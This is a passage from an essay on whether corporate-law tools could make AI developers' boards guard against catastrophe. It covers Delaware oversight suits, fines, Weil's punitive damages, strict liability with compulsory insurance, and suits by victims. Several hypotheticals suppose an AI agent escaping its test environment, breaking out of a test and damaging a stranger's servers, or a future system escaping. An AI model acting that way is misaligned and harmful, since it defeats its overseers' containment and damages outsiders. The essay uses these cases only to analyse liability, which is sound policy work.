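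These costs are harder to insure against than damages, so the $1 million understates the deterrent. But they still come mostly after a disaster. Shareholders' lawyers take their fees from the recovery, so they also have little reason to investigate if the company lost nothing. Bubb and Cohen (2026) point out in *Splitting Caremark's Atom* that Delaware weakened this form of deterrence in 2025 by narrowing shareholders' right to inspect company records.

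### Do boards behave differently?

The evidence that oversight suits change companies' conduct is fairly thin. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware oversight decision since the doctrine began and found that courts rarely impose liability, even though the apparent tightening of the duty has changed what boards do. Shiman calls the doctrine "oversized" because its reputation is stricter than the law. If that is right, boards have been responding partly to an exaggerated threat, and might relax as their lawyers notice how rarely directors are held liable.

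Shapira also reports that boards now spend more time on compliance and document it carefully, and expects this to stop the success rate of oversight suits from rising further. This does not establish that companies harm fewer people, because boards can improve their minutes more easily than their companies' products. Boeing's new safety committee, for example, did not prevent the door plug blowout.

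Suits can even discourage companies from making reforms after a failure. Boeing's board created a safety committee after the second 737 MAX crash, and the judge who let the first suit proceed took this as a sign that the board had not been monitoring safety before. Walmart's promise to overhaul its opioid procedures similarly counted against its leaders. Shapira worries that directors will respond by offering regulators more of the shareholders' money instead of agreeing to reforms. An AI developer's board might likewise hesitate to rebuild its test environments after an agent escaped, although the danger of a second escape would usually be a stronger reason to rebuild them.

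#### The complaint that boards are too careful

In *Against Corporate Oversight*, Ebrahim (2025) thinks fear of liability has made directors too cautious about cyber risk. Ebrahim would rather rely on the business judgment rule, under which judges accept a decision made in good faith if it has a rational basis.

Ebrahim opens with three cases against executives. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up a data breach, the Federal Trade Commission imposed data-protection requirements on the chief executive of the alcohol delivery company Drizly, and the securities regulator charged SolarWinds's security chief but later dropped the case. None of these actions relied on the duty of oversight, and the oversight suit against SolarWinds's directors failed. Executives may well be frightened, but repealing the duty would not protect them from prosecutions like the one against Uber's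 security chief.

Whether a board is too cautious also depends on whose losses count. Buying the $300 million safeguards would be overcautious from the shareholders' point of view, because the company would save only $150 million, but it would make outsiders $600 million a year better off. Ebrahim's argument is stronger when the extra caution produces only paperwork, or keeps a useful and fairly safe product off the market.

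### Does the climate argument carry over to AI?

Winden (2023), in *Caremark's Climate Failure*, argues nearly the opposite, that the duty requires too little of boards facing a catastrophic risk. American companies need to protect their property from worsening natural disasters and prepare for an economy without carbon emissions, but surveys suggest their directors do not consider climate change an important board issue. Directors in Australia and Canada rank it among their companies' top challenges. Winden explains this difference by the countries' different standards for holding directors liable, even though their law has the same roots. This is plausible, but the countries' voters, regulators and weather also differ.

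Shareholders who sue over climate risk face the same legal obstacle as SolarWinds's shareholders. *Can Directors Be Held Liable for a Failure to Oversee Climate Risks?*, published by the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), notes that oversight claims are most likely to succeed where there is a clear regulatory mandate. Much of the damage a warmer climate could do to a company would involve no breach of law. Williams (2025), the law professor who suggested paying derivative recoveries to the injured, is more optimistic, arguing that the existing duty requires boards to consider climate change where it affects something mission critical.

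Winden proposes, among other remedies, applying the oversight standard to how a company handles business risk. Critics usually object that judges are not competent to do this. Winden replies that judges only need expertise, which they could get from the company's own specialists, outside specialists or a broad social consensus.

Much of this also applies to AI. A developer can create an enormous danger without breaking a rule. Its published safety framework could serve as evidence of what its specialists thought necessary. Plaintiffs would get less help from expert consensus, since experts disagree far more about catastrophic AI risk than about whether the climate is warming. Causation might be easier to prove, because one developer could cause a disaster alone, while no single company causes a flood.

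A factory owner that ignores flood risk loses its own factory, so better oversight protects the company from most of the harm. An AI disaster, however, may damage mainly other people's property. Winden's remedy would let shareholders sue over the developer's own $10 billion loss even if the developer had obeyed every law, but it would not cover the $30 billion in harm to outsiders.

#### Going back to the duty of care

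Winden also suggests moving oversight back to the duty of care, where shareholders would not have to prove bad faith. Bubb and Cohen propose this for business risk, with gross negligence as the test. The change would not make most directors pay damages, because the usual charter clause excuses them from paying for carelessness.

Senior executives would be more exposed to liability than directors, because Delaware does not allow a charter to excuse officers from damages in suits brought on the company's behalf. A board is unlikely to approve such a suit while those executives are still in charge, but a bankruptcy trustee or government receiver might. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is suing former officers of Silicon Valley Bank for negligence after the bank's collapse. If an AI developer went bankrupt after a disaster, its chief executive could owe damages for gross negligence even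 if its outside directors owed nothing.

### A separate duty to obey the law

Bubb and Cohen would create a second duty to deal with harm to the public. Their argument depends on the difference between prices and sanctions. A tax on each ton of pollution is a price, and a factory owner may pay it and keep polluting. The fine for running a red light is a sanction, and the driver is supposed to stop even if the trip is worth more than the fine.

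Governments tend to prohibit conduct when they can recognize it more easily than they can measure the damage it does. Nobody knows exactly how much harm a bribe does, for example, so the fine for bribery is not an estimate of that harm. A company that pays bribes whenever the profit exceeds the expected fine is therefore ignoring harm that the fine doesn't measure. Part of its profit may also have come directly from the people the law protects.

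Boards would therefore have to organize their companies to comply with prohibitions, whether or not the risk was central to the business. A shareholder could sue over a grossly negligent compliance process, and the charter could not excuse the directors. Bubb and Cohen imagine a trucking company that carefully records drivers' hours but pays bonuses for deliveries nobody could make within the legal limit. An AI company might similarly run a strict safety review but pay the review staff bonuses only when models ship on time.

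If the board breached this duty, the directors would owe the company its losses, with no deduction for illegal profits. Bubb and Cohen considered but rejected measuring damages by the harm to society, because the laws that companies break do not measure that harm and the money would go to the company anyway. Their plan would let the company recover more of its existing loss but would not increase the loss that counts.

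The easier standard of proof should raise a suit's chance of success. If it doubled that chance from the formula's 20 percent to 40 percent, the board's expected payment would rise to $2 million a year.

Companies might respond by leaving Delaware. Texas lets companies bar derivative suits by shareholders with less than 3 percent of the stock, and eXp World Holdings mentioned pending derivative litigation when considering a move there. Bubb and Cohen answer that if states let companies profit from crime, Congress may take over, as it did in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Their plan also works only if Delaware judges treat this kind of gross negligence as disloyalty, since otherwise the charter clause would still apply. The more serious weakness for AI is that the duty covers only conduct the law already forbids.

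### Higher fines

Fines increase the corporate loss directly. If legislators raised fines until the $40 billion disaster cost the developer $40 billion instead of $10 billion, the $300 million safeguards would save the company an expected $600 million a year. A board loyal only to shareholders would then buy the safeguards. The oversight suit would have almost no effect on that decision, since its likely recovery would still be around $250 million.

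If regulators caught only half of violations, the fine would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be about $80 billion, and a company cannot pay more than it has. A regulator could avoid this limit by fining developers before any disaster, for running the risk, but it would need to know which developers were running it.

Bubb and Cohen also object that even a good compliance system misses some violations. Fines large enough to prevent all of them could ruin a company that had done everything reasonable, or push companies to spend more on prevention than the harm justifies.

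Companies can also influence the officials who impose fines. Duke Energy, an electric utility, paid $100 million after one of its pipes ruptured and released toxic wastewater into a river. Shareholders accused its directors of relying on friendly relations with the state's environmental regulator. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors in 2017 because the shareholders had not shown illegal corruption, although Chief Justice Strine dissented. Shapira thinks the decision was wrong, partly because it encourages companies to spend money winning over regulators instead of buying safer equipment.

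### Weil's punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters that no company could pay for. In an essay for Noema, Weil adds that once damages would bankrupt a developer and exhaust its insurance, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

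Weil would collect the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents whose victims the developer can still compensate. The goal, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is to make developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $4 trillion catastrophe and a 10 percent yearly chance of causing a $50 million accident. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $400 million a year, but a developer worth $100 billion could cover at most $10 million of that. To make the developer bear the remaining $390 million, a court would have to add $3.9 billion in punitive damages to each $50 million accident, because 10 percent of $3.9 billion is $390 million.

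This would increase the corporate loss while the company could still pay. Shareholders could sue the directors over nearly $4 billion instead of $50 million. Unlike ordinary damages, this would in effect make the risk of a catastrophe a corporate loss before the catastrophe happened.

#### What could go wrong

A developer might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely, so Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. If a chatbot libeled someone, a better filter for names would do nothing to stop a future system from escaping, so the developer would owe no punitive damages. If an agent broke out of a test and damaged a stranger's servers, the same fix might reduce both dangers.

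The proposal works only if small accidents come before a catastrophe. In a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with catastrophes that come without such "warning shots". Liability also cannot make the leading company pay for harm done by rivals that cut corners to catch up.

American constitutional law may be a bigger obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be lawful, and the award in the example is 78 times the compensation. In 2007 it added that a court may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. A 1993 decision is more helpful to Weil. The justices upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But that scheme had an intended victim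 and a fairly predictable payoff, whereas a judge in Weil's kind of case would have to rely on an expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. If the expert put it at 1 in 10,000 and the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the award would be about ten times too large.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

A simpler change is strict liability. American law already imposes it for unusually dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares building frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. According to Harvard College (2026), by February 2026 Weil was combining strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

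With insurance, a developer pays for the risk of a disaster every year, even if none occurs. If the law made the developer responsible for the whole $40 billion and required it to insure that sum, a fair premium would be $800 million a year at a 2 percent risk and $200 million at 0.5 percent. The safeguards would cut the premium by $600 million, so the board would have a reason to spend $300 million on them this year.

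The nuclear industry has used a version of this system for decades. The operator of an American nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident cost more than that, all the operators would have to contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total coverage to around $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers with good safety practices, and that a cap on liability could persuade developers to take part.

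Strict liability increases the corporate loss, but insurance then shifts most of it to the insurer, and a cap removes any loss above the limit. Directors could therefore owe less in a shareholder oversight suit even though their company had stronger reasons to be careful.

The main difficulty is pricing the insurance, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the one insurers have for shipwrecks. An insurer might charge all developers the same high premium, which would not reward careful ones, or refuse to sell the policy at all. A shared fund would also be harder to build for AI than for nuclear power. Around 95 reactors contribute to the American nuclear fund, while five large AI developers would each have to find $8 billion to cover a $40 billion disaster. Victims would bear any loss above the fund's limit unless taxpayers helped them.

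Supporters of AI liability disagree about how much to rely on it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI. But if judges cannot estimate the risk and insurers will not cover it, a regulator that can inspect a model before its release may be more likely than liability to prevent a disaster.

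### Letting victims sue the directors

A legislature could bypass the corporate-loss requirement by allowing people injured by an AI system to sue directors who had ignored the danger in bad faith. Victims could sue even if no regulator had fined the company and no customers had left, and they would keep any money they won. Delaware law would not let the company reimburse the directors, because it permits reimbursement only when directors acted in good faith.

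Such a right would help most where shareholders have no claim, as with the chatbot that caused $4 billion in damage at no cost to its developer. It would help less after the $40 billion disaster, because $250 million from the directors would cover less than 1 percent of the victims' unpaid losses. The victims would also have to compete with one another, and with the company's shareholders, for the same insurance.

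Bubb and Cohen doubt that penalties on individuals can replace duties on the company. The sum needed to deter someone quickly exceeds what that person owns. In a large organization there may be no single person to blame, and the company often keeps the profits from taking the risk, so it still has a reason to encourage it. They think personal penalties work best alongside a duty to monitor. Ebrahim's worry about excessive caution also applies more strongly here, because a director might face thousands of plaintiffs instead of one suit on the company's behalf.

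Criminal law can deter directors and executives regardless of their wealth. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. He had left sanitation to his staff and was fined only $250, but the conviction gave him a criminal record. Blue Bell's former chief executive pleaded guilty under the same federal food law. Prosecutors in such cases need not show that the company lost money or that the executive intended any harm, although the Court allowed a defense for executives who were powerless to prevent the violation.
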